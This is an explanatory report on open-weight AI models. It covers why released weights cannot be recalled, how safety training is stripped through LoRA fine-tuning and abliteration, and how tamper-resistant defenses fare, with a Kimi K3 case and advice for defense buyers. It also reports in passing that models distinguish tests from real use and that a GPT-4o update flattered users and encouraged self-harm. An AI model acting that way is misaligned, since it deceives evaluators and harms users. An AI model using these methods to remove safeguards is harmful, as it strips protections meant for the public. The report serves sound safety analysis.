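# Open-weight AI models that cannot be patched or recalled: the argument and what it means for defense buyers

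## What the argument claims and what its terms mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, and whoever has them can run the model and change it. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is available only through a service whose operator keeps the weights.

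Since 2023, AI safety researchers have argued that publishing a model's weights carries a risk that hosting the model does not. Anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards with further training, and the developer cannot repair or recall that copy. The argument matters to armed forces and governments both because they might want to buy such a model and because it is equally available to their adversaries.

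### Weights, fine-tuning and safety training

A language model turns text into numbers, runs them through a long calculation, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the constants in that calculation. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the output is useful, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models. The finished weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the whole model without the developer's servers.

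The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access to AI models, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to releases that include weights, training data and code. The argument applies to models whose weights have left the developer's control. People often call all such models "open source", although most of these releases leave out the training data and code.

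Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of chosen examples. It costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did, and developers themselves rely on it for safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes three techniques. In the first, developers collect hostile prompts, pair them with safe answers, and train the model to imitate those answers. In the second, a separate "reward model" scores answers for safety, and reinforcement learning trains the main model to produce answers that score highly. In the third, context distillation, the model answers prompts that have a safety instruction placed in front of them, and developers then train it to give the same answers without the instruction.

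Safety training makes a model likely to refuse, but it does not delete what the model learned earlier about malware or explosives. In *unRLHF*, Gade, Ladish and Lermen (2023) compare the result to a fence with the capabilities still behind it. Because training produced the refusals, more training can remove them.

Hosted services usually run filters outside the model to check requests and answers for signs of misuse. A developer can publish these filters with the weights, but anyone running their own copy can easily switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

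### Patch, recall and fork

A patch is a change that corrects a fault in a model already in use. A recall withdraws a released model so that existing copies stop being used. A fork is a modified version of a published model, kept and distributed by someone other than the original developer.

The phrase "cannot be patched", which proponents of the argument tend to use about open weights, is too loose because it does not distinguish between publishing a corrected version, getting holders to adopt it, and disabling the old copies. The operator of a hosted model does all three at once by replacing the weights on its own servers. Every user then gets the new version with the next request and can no longer use the old one, as when OpenAI reverted GPT-4o to an earlier version in 2025.

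The developer of an open-weight model can publish corrected weights, but each holder decides whether to install them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that updates work only if downstream developers voluntarily adopt them. A careful ministry might do so within days, but someone who deliberately stripped the safeguards has no reason to. Forks make adoption harder because correcting the original model doesn't change the fork's weights, so whoever maintains the fork has to redo the work.

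Nobody can disable old copies. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can remove a model from their sites, which Bengio and colleagues count as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Removal stops downloads from that site, but a copy on someone's disk can still run or be uploaded to another site. A developer can therefore offer a patch for an open-weight model but cannot impose it, and cannot recall the model at all.

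### The premises

With the terms fixed, the argument has four premises.

1. Release puts complete copies of the model into the hands of people the developer does not know.
2. Those people can remove the safeguards cheaply and keep the capability.
3. The developer can neither change nor withdraw those copies.
4. Some harm that comes to light after release will be serious enough to matter.

Premise 1 is close to a definition of release, but in practice a person can hold a copy and be unable to run it. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the company recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips that run such models, which rules out most individuals. This hardware requirement protects less than it seems to because, as Tse and colleagues observe, ordinary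 users need not do the difficult work. A well-equipped team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else.

Premise 2 is an experimental claim, and both halves of it matter because a method that removed refusals but ruined the model's capabilities would be no use to an attacker. The early evidence came from Llama 2, where researchers cut refusals to about one percent for under $200 with no loss on general tests. The premise is strongest for safeguards that work by refusal and weaker where the developer filtered dangerous material out of the original training data, since the model then has much less dangerous knowledge to expose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which such filtering made a model over ten times more resistant to learning biohazard material through fine-tuning than safeguards added after training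 did.

Premise 3 follows from what a downloaded file is, and hardly anyone disputes it.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the hardest to establish. The premise has become more plausible since 2023. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those were mostly hosted models, but open-weight models are not far behind. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose July 2026 figures Commey cites, puts their lag in cyber capability at four to seven months. The "after release" part of the premise also has support, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a developer may publish weights without having seen everything the model can do. A fault that hurts ordinary users would also satisfy the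 premise, even without misuse.

### One modest conclusion and two strong ones

The modest conclusion is that a developer should assess a model before release as if its safeguards were already gone. This conclusion requires little beyond premises 1 to 3. If some holders will run the model without safeguards, a test of the safeguarded version does not measure the model as they will use it. And if the developer cannot act on the copies after release, the decision to publish is its last chance to control how the model is used.

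In practice, this means developers attack their own models before release. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful purposes, reported that the altered versions did not reach its threshold for high capability, and published the weights. A developer can accept the whole argument up to this point and still release a model's weights.

Tse and colleagues turn the modest conclusion into a release rule. They accept full publication if the risk is acceptable both for the model itself and for "uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned" variants. They prescribe staged or restricted access if the risk is tolerable only with mitigations, and suspension if the model crosses a red line. They also hold that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a hosted one, because a host can reduce some of the risk through monitoring and restricted access. The framework deserves attention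 partly because one of the two organizations behind it is Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own frontier weights and would have commercial reasons to resist the argument. Z.AI had vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model first, then opened wider hosted access, and released the weights only after the safety evaluations.

The strong conclusions are "do not release" and "do not buy". Both appear in public debate as if they followed from the same premises.

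### From Llama 2 to the International AI Safety Report

Early papers show the step from the modest version of the argument to the strong one. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. That October, Gade and colleagues showed that they could cheaply undo its safety training and presented the result as a case against publishing weights. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish were more restrained in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023, revised 2024). They wrote that publishing weights is "an action that cannot be reversed" and that a developer cannot recall a model that later proves capable of significant misuse. But they acknowledged that access to weights makes certain research possible and that the misuse risk from models of the time was limited. They recommended that developers evaluate the risks from fine-tuning before deciding to release weights.

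In a forum post about the same experiments, the three went further and encouraged Meta to reconsider its policy of publishing powerful models. They again acknowledged the benefits of publishing, but judged that the harm from future releases would outweigh them. That judgment is an additional premise that the experiments could not establish. A refusal rate measures how completely someone has removed a safeguard, but not how much damage the model would do without it or how much good the model would do with it.

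In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues state as settled that once weights are public, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". The 2025 edition contained the same sentence, which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote in *Deep Ignorance*. More than 100 experts guided the 2026 report, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organizations. Its recommendation is modest. Developers should evaluate the risks before releasing weights, and the evaluation should include extra tests that allow for fine-tuning by bad actors. The report adds that for models not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of publication may outweigh the additional risk.

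### What the strong conclusions would need

A "do not release" judgment requires a comparison, usually of marginal risk, which is the amount by which a release raises danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration followed that kind of reasoning in 2024, when it concluded that the evidence on the models of that time did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor and act. A known weakness of marginal risk is that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount and still add up to a large increase.

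Commey's model shows most clearly why the premises leave the matter open, because it includes the two central ones: sophisticated attackers can strip the default safeguards, and every open release carries a penalty because it can't be recalled. Commey then considers which groups withholding would delay. Suppose each group, if denied the AI model, finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). If the AI model adds an amount q to a group's capability, release therefore adds q·e^(−λt) on average, compared with withholding.

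Commey sets the baseline rate λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, release has added about 0.39q for these attackers and 0.50q for defenders, who gain more because they had fewer ways around the restriction. Casual attackers have almost no other route, so their λ is near zero and they gain nearly the full q. Commey compared four policies, from hosted access only to weights with minimal restrictions, and found each of them best for some choice of values. The ranking depends on how many casual attackers there are, how much harm they do, and how much protection defenders build with what they gain. Because the values are illustrative and unmeasured, the exercise cannot settle whether a given model should be published. It does establish that the question cannot be settled only by showing that safeguards are removable and released copies are permanent.

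There are also options between full release and no release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends that developers committed to publishing weights invest in safeguards that survive wide distribution and modification, though it acknowledges that these methods are at an early stage.

The premises support "do not release" more directly than "do not buy", because they describe what strangers can do with their copies and what the developer cannot do about it. Premise 3 also means that the vendor cannot alter or withdraw a copy the buyer has downloaded, which is a protection some buyers need. Commey reports that a US national-security memorandum of June 2026 requires agencies to prevent vendors or adversaries from unilaterally disabling or materially modifying mission systems. To justify "do not buy", one would have to show that the buyer's own copy would serve the buyer worse than the alternatives,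 which are often hosted models that a vendor can change overnight.

### Two questions for a defense buyer

A defense buyer therefore has two questions to answer, and they call for different evidence.

Premises 1 to 3 bear directly on what others can do with the same model, and the purchase hardly affects this. Once the weights are public, an adversary has them whether or not the ministry signs a contract. The adversary can run the model without safeguards for its own ends. It can also search its copy at leisure for inputs that make the model fail, then try them on the buyer's system.

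The buyer's own copy faces different risks, because a stranger who strips the safeguards from another copy doesn't change the buyer's weights. Bengio and colleagues warn that organizations building on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. According to Tse and colleagues, fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training, and a defense contractor adapting a model to military documents would be doing that kind of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through many hands before reaching a user, and anyone along the way could insert a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a chosen input triggers. Even intact safeguards can be a fault if the model refuses legitimate military work.

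The buyer can address all of these by checking where the file came from, controlling who can alter it, retesting after every round of fine-tuning, and installing patches when the developer offers them. These steps do not take any capability away from an adversary. If an adversary has a copy with the safeguards removed, that does not show that the buyer's copy, with its safeguards in place, is unsafe.

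## How safety training is removed from released weights, and at what cost

Premise 2 is that a holder of the weights can strip a model's safeguards cheaply and that the model still works afterward. Researchers have tested both claims since 2023, mostly with low-rank adaptation, which retrains the model slightly, and abliteration, which edits the weights directly without training.

### Low-rank adaptation and abliteration

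A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers called weight matrices. At each step, the model multiplies a list of input numbers x by a weight matrix W to get an output, h = Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in W, and the training software must hold several more values in memory for each one. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) cites a figure of more than 780 gigabytes of memory to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights this way, far more than any single chip of the time held.

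Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves W alone and adds a correction to it:

h = Wx + BAx

Only A and B change during training, and both are long and thin. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, A might have 10 rows and B 10 columns. Together they would hold 160,000 numbers, against 64 million in W. B starts as all zeros, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. Because W never changes, the software can store it in a compressed form. Lermen and colleagues put the memory needed for a 70-billion-weight model in one such form at 70 to 80 gigabytes, so the model fits on one data-center chip. The finished A and B make a small file that other people can add to their own copies of the model. Companies use the same technique to adapt models to their own work, and stripping safeguards differs mainly in the training examples.

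Abliteration relies on how models represent refusal internally. As a model reads a request, its internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The points for requests it will refuse tend to lie to one side of the points for requests it will answer, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives a direction. Arditi and colleagues established in 2024 that this direction controls refusal (recounted in Young 2026, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*). In 13 chat models, adding it made the model refuse and removing it suppressed refusals. Abliteration changes the weights so that the model can no longer produce a signal along that direction, but leaves most of what the model knows in place. Some later researchers found that refusal occupies several directions, and newer versions of the technique remove more than one.

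### The Llama experiments

In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from the 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 and reported that the model kept its general capabilities. Lermen and colleagues did the same to the 70-billion-weight version, on one chip and within the same budget. On their own benchmark of 783 harmful requests in seven categories, such as hacking, the original model refused 744 and the altered model refused 5. A person read the altered model's answers to catch refusals that automatic phrase matching had missed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the original model scored 0.62 and the altered model scored 0.63. The altered model also became more willing to reproduce copyrighted material, although the training examples did not cover copyright.

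The price then fell quickly. Volkov removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes for under $2.50, and from the 8-billion-parameter version in five minutes for under 50 cents. The resulting add-on took up less than 100 megabytes. People without a research budget had already published a good stripped version of the larger model, 20 days after Meta released the original.

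These experiments show that refusals nearly vanish and general exam scores hold, but not that the harmful answers are accurate or dangerous. Volkov warns that the usual measure counts attempts to reply, so a model that produced gibberish could score well on it. MMLU scores don't show that the answers would work either, because a model can pass a chemistry exam and still give instructions that fail in a laboratory. Volkov judged the harmful answers reasonably good "to the naked eye", and Lermen and colleagues printed samples, but neither paper reports a check by specialists.

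Later work gives some reason to distinguish a model's willingness to comply with unsafe requests from its ability to carry them out. Young cites an experiment in which removing a single refusal direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while the model's score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Someone who removes a model's safety training gains access to abilities the model already had, which may be limited if the model is weak.

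Stripping a model can also do damage that exam scores don't show. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares original and stripped models from two families on decisions that gave them nothing to refuse, and the originals refused none of 10,800. The stripped models made more optimistic decisions in both families, while their expressed confidence rose in one and fell in the other. These changes matter to anyone relying on a stripped model's judgment, but hardly to an attacker who wants text on a forbidden subject.

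### Newer and larger models

Llama 2 is now old and weak, so the premise needs evidence from newer models. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorist use of technology, published a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorist activity. The models refused outright 57 percent of the time. Two of the 27 were publicly downloadable copies that third parties had stripped of safeguards, and these complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Two models are a small sample, but Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Among the unstripped models, the pilot found no clear divide between open-weight and hosted ones, and one of the two safest was Falcon3, which is open-weight.

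Young compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that some newer models resisted the removal of safety training better than their predecessors, but there was no general trend. The test used 972 harmful requests and the same search effort for each model. After direction-based abliteration, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower than its predecessor's to 37 points higher. With a method that optimizes the edit without looking for a direction, the range was from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Because the search effort was fixed, a model that resisted in this test may still give way to a longer search.

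The largest models have received less testing. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) abliterated 24 models, up to Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters (weights). On their own test set, Kimi K2's refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100 to 7 percent, while it still refused 44 to 100 percent of requests in other categories. On requests from public benchmarks, the drop was smaller, from 88 to 51 percent. No model lost more than 0.028 on MMLU. The study used about 600 hours of chip time.

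The three researchers work for Cracken AI, which wants unrestricted models for authorized hacking tests, so they had an interest in removing the safety training successfully. They nonetheless report that the standard procedure failed entirely on Mistral-Large and GLM 4.7. The type of safety training and the model's architecture helped predict which models the procedure would fail on, but model size did not.

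Fine-tuning has also removed safeguards at this scale. In April 2026, Yong and colleagues stripped those of Kimi K2.5 with $500 of fine-tuning, and the model seemed to keep nearly all its capabilities, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* When Moonshot published Kimi K3 that July, nobody had publicly shown whether the same method would work on it. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that bypassing the safeguards of K3's successor raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0.3 percent to as much as 99.4 percent. On this evidence, a bigger model's safeguards are not reliably harder to defeat.

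### Safeguards built to survive tampering

The main objection to premise 2 is that it describes ordinary safety training, and developers could build something sturdier. The best-known attempt is Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer first suppresses the dangerous knowledge by conventional means. Then the training program simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, measures how far the attack succeeded, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do worse. It repeats this many times with different simulated attacks. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimize

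λ₁ · E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L₂(θ)

L₁ is low when the safeguard survives the attack, E averages over the simulated attacks, and L₂ penalizes any loss of general ability. The two λ values set how much weight each aim gets.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing would score 25 percent. The undefended model scored 70.5 percent. They then ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on defended versions. After the attacks, the average score recovered to 64.9 percent with a conventional method of suppressing knowledge, but reached only 35.2 percent with TAR. TAR also reduced accuracy on other subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 percent.

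Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of TAR's own test attacks five times each, changing only the random element in training. For every attack, the best of the five runs recovered accuracy above 60 percent, close to the undefended model's. The best run matters more than the average because an attacker can try again. Small changes to the training setup made the attacks succeed more consistently.

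They also found much worse side effects than the original tests showed. The defended model's score on grade-school math problems fell from 74.4 to 4.8, and it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. The early version of the TAR paper that they examined claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning (a step is one small adjustment of the weights), while the version published in 2025 claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

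This gap between internal and outside tests is common. Casper and colleagues observe that developers of such defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside testers find that the best defenses withstand several hundred steps. They add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defense can therefore be a technical advance and still add almost nothing to the cost of an attack.

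A broader test, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models, five of which had special defenses. It graded harmful answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a harder version of MMLU. Without that limit, the most harmful-looking version of one model fell from 59 to 18 percent on the exam, and such a model may be of little practical use to an attacker. With the limit, every model still reached a harm score of at least 0.74 under its worst attack. TAR lowered the worst-case harm score by 0.12, but it had cut the model's exam score from about 45 to 18 percent before any attack. Larger models did no better, with a 32-billion-weight model reaching 0.88 and a 70-billion-weight model 0.93.

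The defenses gave some protection against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to a short run with few harmful examples and tuned the defense against it. Under those conditions, one method cut the harm score on an 8-billion-weight model from 0.56 to 0.07, but the full-strength attack still broke it.

A defense against fine-tuning may also fail against an attacker who doesn't fine-tune. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and another defense, SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. Simple attacks that needed no fine-tuning, including abliteration, raised the rate of harmful answers from mostly below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. TAR held up better than SEAM. These figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because abliteration counted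 as successful if any of many edited versions of the model answered the request. Also training the models against abliteration lowered the success rates by 10 to 20 percent.

All these defenses leave some dangerous knowledge in the weights and try to keep it out of reach. Deleting it would be better. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026), who work at Reflection, tested whether a developer can do that after training. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities, in models of up to 8 billion weights. None of the methods achieved all three goals of removing the target capability, withstanding attack and sparing neighboring skills.

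In one experiment, researchers trained a model to refuse geography questions, and it refused all 159 in the test. They then had a weaker model propose possible answers and asked the first model about each one. When the right answer was on the list, the first model picked it 90.8 percent of the time, against 96.2 percent for the version without refusal training, so it clearly still had the knowledge. Over all 159 questions, however, this method did no better than taking the weaker model's most common answer, so an attacker would have gained little from it.

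Removing a skill was no easier. Proud and Fram tried to delete a model's ability to program in Perl while keeping other programming languages. Editing the whole model at once cut its success rate from 46 to 11 percent within six training steps, leaving hardly any room to stop at the right moment. Editing a single layer was easier to control, but in all five clean attempts, training on eight examples restored at least half of what the model had lost.

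### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Filtering the original training data avoids this problem and is the strongest answer to premise 2 so far. It is the source of the tenfold gain in resistance that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites. The attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which takes suitable material and some understanding of it. Casper and colleagues cite a filtering method that used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents.

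Casper and colleagues also report that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering, and poorly on narrow scientific topics and general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply. OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss proved ineffective in one evaluation. Filtering also cannot stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge. A model trained without material on biological threats still answered questions about them when researchers gave it a relevant textbook or paper to read. A developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and would then have to train the model again.

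Filtering training data is hard in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills, as ChinaTechNews.com reports in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it did not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limited aim fits what filtering can plausibly do. Struppek and colleagues later measured 99.4 percent compliance, but a model can agree to help with an attack and be bad at it, so their result doesn't show that the filtering failed. Judging the filter would require measuring how well the model performs hacking tasks after someone has removed its refusals and tried to retrain the missing skills.

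### Fine-tuning on hosted models

A second objection is that hosted models have the same weakness. Many operators let customers fine-tune a model through a service without handing over the weights. Lermen and colleagues recount that in 2023 Xiangyu Qi and co-authors used OpenAI's service to undo a model's safety training with a tiny set of examples. Operators responded by screening the training data, but screening can fail. Hossain and colleagues cite 2025 work by Dillon Bowen and others, including researchers at the AI safety organization FAR.AI, on training data that makes a model harmful without setting off the operator's filters.

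The objection is correct about the vulnerability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* replies that removing safety training is far cheaper when the weights are public, and also irreversible. The claim about cost looks weak, since the attack on OpenAI's service cost only a few dollars, but the claim about irreversibility is sound. The customer's altered model stays on the operator's servers, so an operator that discovers the abuse can delete the model, close the account and tighten the screening for everyone. It can also add safeguards during fine-tuning or repair the model afterward, and Hossain and colleagues point out that both require central control. The operator may notice too late to prevent harm, but it can block further attacks of the same kind, which the publisher of open weights cannot do.

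### Safeguards lost by accident

Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safety training by accident, as Tse and colleagues warn. Qi's group found this in the same 2023 experiments, and Hossain and colleagues confirmed it across their collection of models. For the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model, the average harm score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. The accidental loss is partial, but the user may not notice it because the model's general abilities hardly change.

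Defenses that fail against attackers may still help prevent accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues tested one that made no difference to the average score after malicious fine-tuning but lowered the score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Qi and colleagues, who are otherwise highly critical of such methods, consider protection against accidents real progress. A modest defense may be enough for an organization that wants its own copy to keep refusing after it adapts the model, because it faces no attacker at that stage.

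## Patches, recalls, forks and defensive use after a release

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not have rolled back and that had over three million downloads a month when they wrote.

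In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published the weights of a model family called WizardLM-2 and took them down about a day later because, it said, it had missed a toxicity test required before release. By then other people had copies, and some uploaded them to Hugging Face again. This supports premise 3, that a developer cannot recall released copies. It provides little evidence about premise 4, that serious harm will come to light after release, because the team withdrew the weights over a skipped test rather than a known danger.

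Advocates of open weights mostly accept premise 3. They dispute how much it matters.

### Kimi K3 before and after July 27, 2026

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users through its own apps and programming interface on July 16, 2026, and promised the weights by July 27, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. For those eleven days, K3 was a hosted model. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted at the launch that outside developers could not yet inspect, modify or run it themselves. Moonshot could retrain it, filter requests, block accounts or switch it off. It did restrict access within days, but for a commercial reason. Demand had exceeded its computing capacity, so it stopped taking new subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

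On July 23, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of K3's hacking ability in two exercises. In the first, ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. But K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

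The second exercise simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest US models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. They cautioned that the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

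They also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. They had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure what the models could do at full ability, so those models' scores overstate what an ordinary customer could get.

These results came out four days before the weights were due. Moonshot could still have tightened K3's safeguards, trained some of the hacking ability out of it, or postponed publication. Stronger refusals alone would probably not have lasted long, given how cheaply people remove them. Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face on July 27, along with some of the software for running the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. After that, it could still change its own service, publish newer models and advise people who had copies of K3, but it could no longer change those copies.

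The test gives premise 4 only modest support, because K3 was well behind the best hosted models. It is also an early measurement, and K3's hacking ability may grow because people with the weights can train it further on hacking or build better tools around it. AISI noted in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study of earlier open-weight models, that it had probably underestimated them slightly because it had made no special effort to improve their performance. It planned to test K3 on the same basis once the weights were public.

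More testing before release would help, but it cannot rule out surprises. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

### Who installs a patch

One reply to the argument that open-weight models cannot be patched is that developers keep publishing better versions, and users can try to repair their own copies in the meantime. How well this works depends on whom the fault hurts. If a model flatters its user or makes things up, the user is harmed and has good reason to install a fix. But if the fault is that the model helps people break into other people's computers, a user who wants to do that has little reason to install the fix.

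For example, Moonshot launched K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as a hosted model in late October 2026 and had put the weights on Hugging Face by November 5, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes the model as built on the same base as K3, with further training and a deliberately reduced ability to write exploits. A company that switches to K3.1 Pro gets a better model that is less able to write exploits, but an attacker can keep using K3's July weights, which helped with exploits even before anyone had altered them. The attacker misses the general improvements, and K3 will become less useful as defenders fix the weaknesses it can find, but Moonshot cannot speed that up.

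Hosting companies can do more, especially with very large models. Few people own the hardware that K3 needs, so most users will rent access from a hosting company. That company can install a corrected version for all its customers at once, filter their requests, or stop offering the model. Moonshot worked with such companies before the release, so it already has some of the contacts it would need.

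Small models are much harder to control through hosting companies. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud provider can monitor them. By 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many of them modified versions of others. Hosting companies also have no control over a government or criminal group that runs a model of any size on its own machines.

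Gomes would move the controls into the hardware. Chips would certify what they were running, and uncertified work would face computing limits. This could come closer to a recall than anything available now, because a forbidden model could run on fewer machines. But Gomes lists older hardware, large-scale certification and civil liberties among the unsolved problems. Chips already in use would keep running old copies for years.

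### Why a model is harder to repair than a program

Advocates often compare open weights to open-source software, where outsiders find faults and fix them for everyone. The comparison holds up well for finding faults. Tse and colleagues note that outside researchers can check a developer's claims against the model's behavior, and that testers can attack a model with the same tools an adversary would use. Much of the evidence on how easily safeguards can be removed exists because outsiders could experiment on the weights.

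Source code is text that people can read, so a security fix can be passed on to modified versions of a program. The patch may change only a few lines, for instance to make the program check the length of an input before copying it. Someone who maintains a modified version can read those lines and see whether they affect the modifications. If the surrounding code is the same in both versions, a standard tool merges the patch automatically. The maintainer then runs the tests and publishes the result, often the same day.

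A correction to a model may change billions of numbers, and none of them is labeled as the cause of the fault. Suppose the original weights are W, and the developer's correction D produces W + D. Meanwhile, a maintainer has fine-tuned the original for medical work, which added a change F and produced W + F. The maintainer can add the correction to the fork in minutes:

W + F + D

This sometimes works, but F came from training that started at W, so D may disturb what the model learned about medicine. F may also cancel part of D, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. The maintainer cannot tell whether either has happened by reading the numbers, so the combined model needs testing. It is often safer to repeat the fine-tuning from W + D, which requires the original training examples, computing time and another round of tests.

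A fork that consists of a LoRA add-on has the same difficulty. The add-on will load onto the corrected model if the weight matrices have the same shapes, but it was trained with the old one. If the developer releases the correction only in a new model with a different design, the maintainer has nothing to merge and must start again.

This makes shared flaws slow to eliminate. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few base models, an unresolved flaw can cause related failures in all those applications. Announcing a fix also tells attackers what was wrong. Software has the same problem, but a fork that needs retraining is likely to stay exposed longer than a program that needs a few changed lines. The fork reply is therefore a good reason to expect that someone will find a fault, but a much weaker reason to expect that the repair will reach most copies.

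### The case for defenders

Others accept that attackers will use open-weight models but reply that defenders need them too. More than 200 companies and other organizations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated July 24. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse." They oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. They add that hosted models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

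Many of the letter's signatories would profit from wider use of open weights. Nvidia and AMD sell chips, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computing power, and Meta and Mistral publish open-weight models. Palantir, a defense contractor, also signed. OpenAI signed too, but its head of strategic futures, Dean W. Ball, argued that same month that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism," Scientific American reported. Companies that sell hosted models have the opposite interest, since free weights compete with their products.

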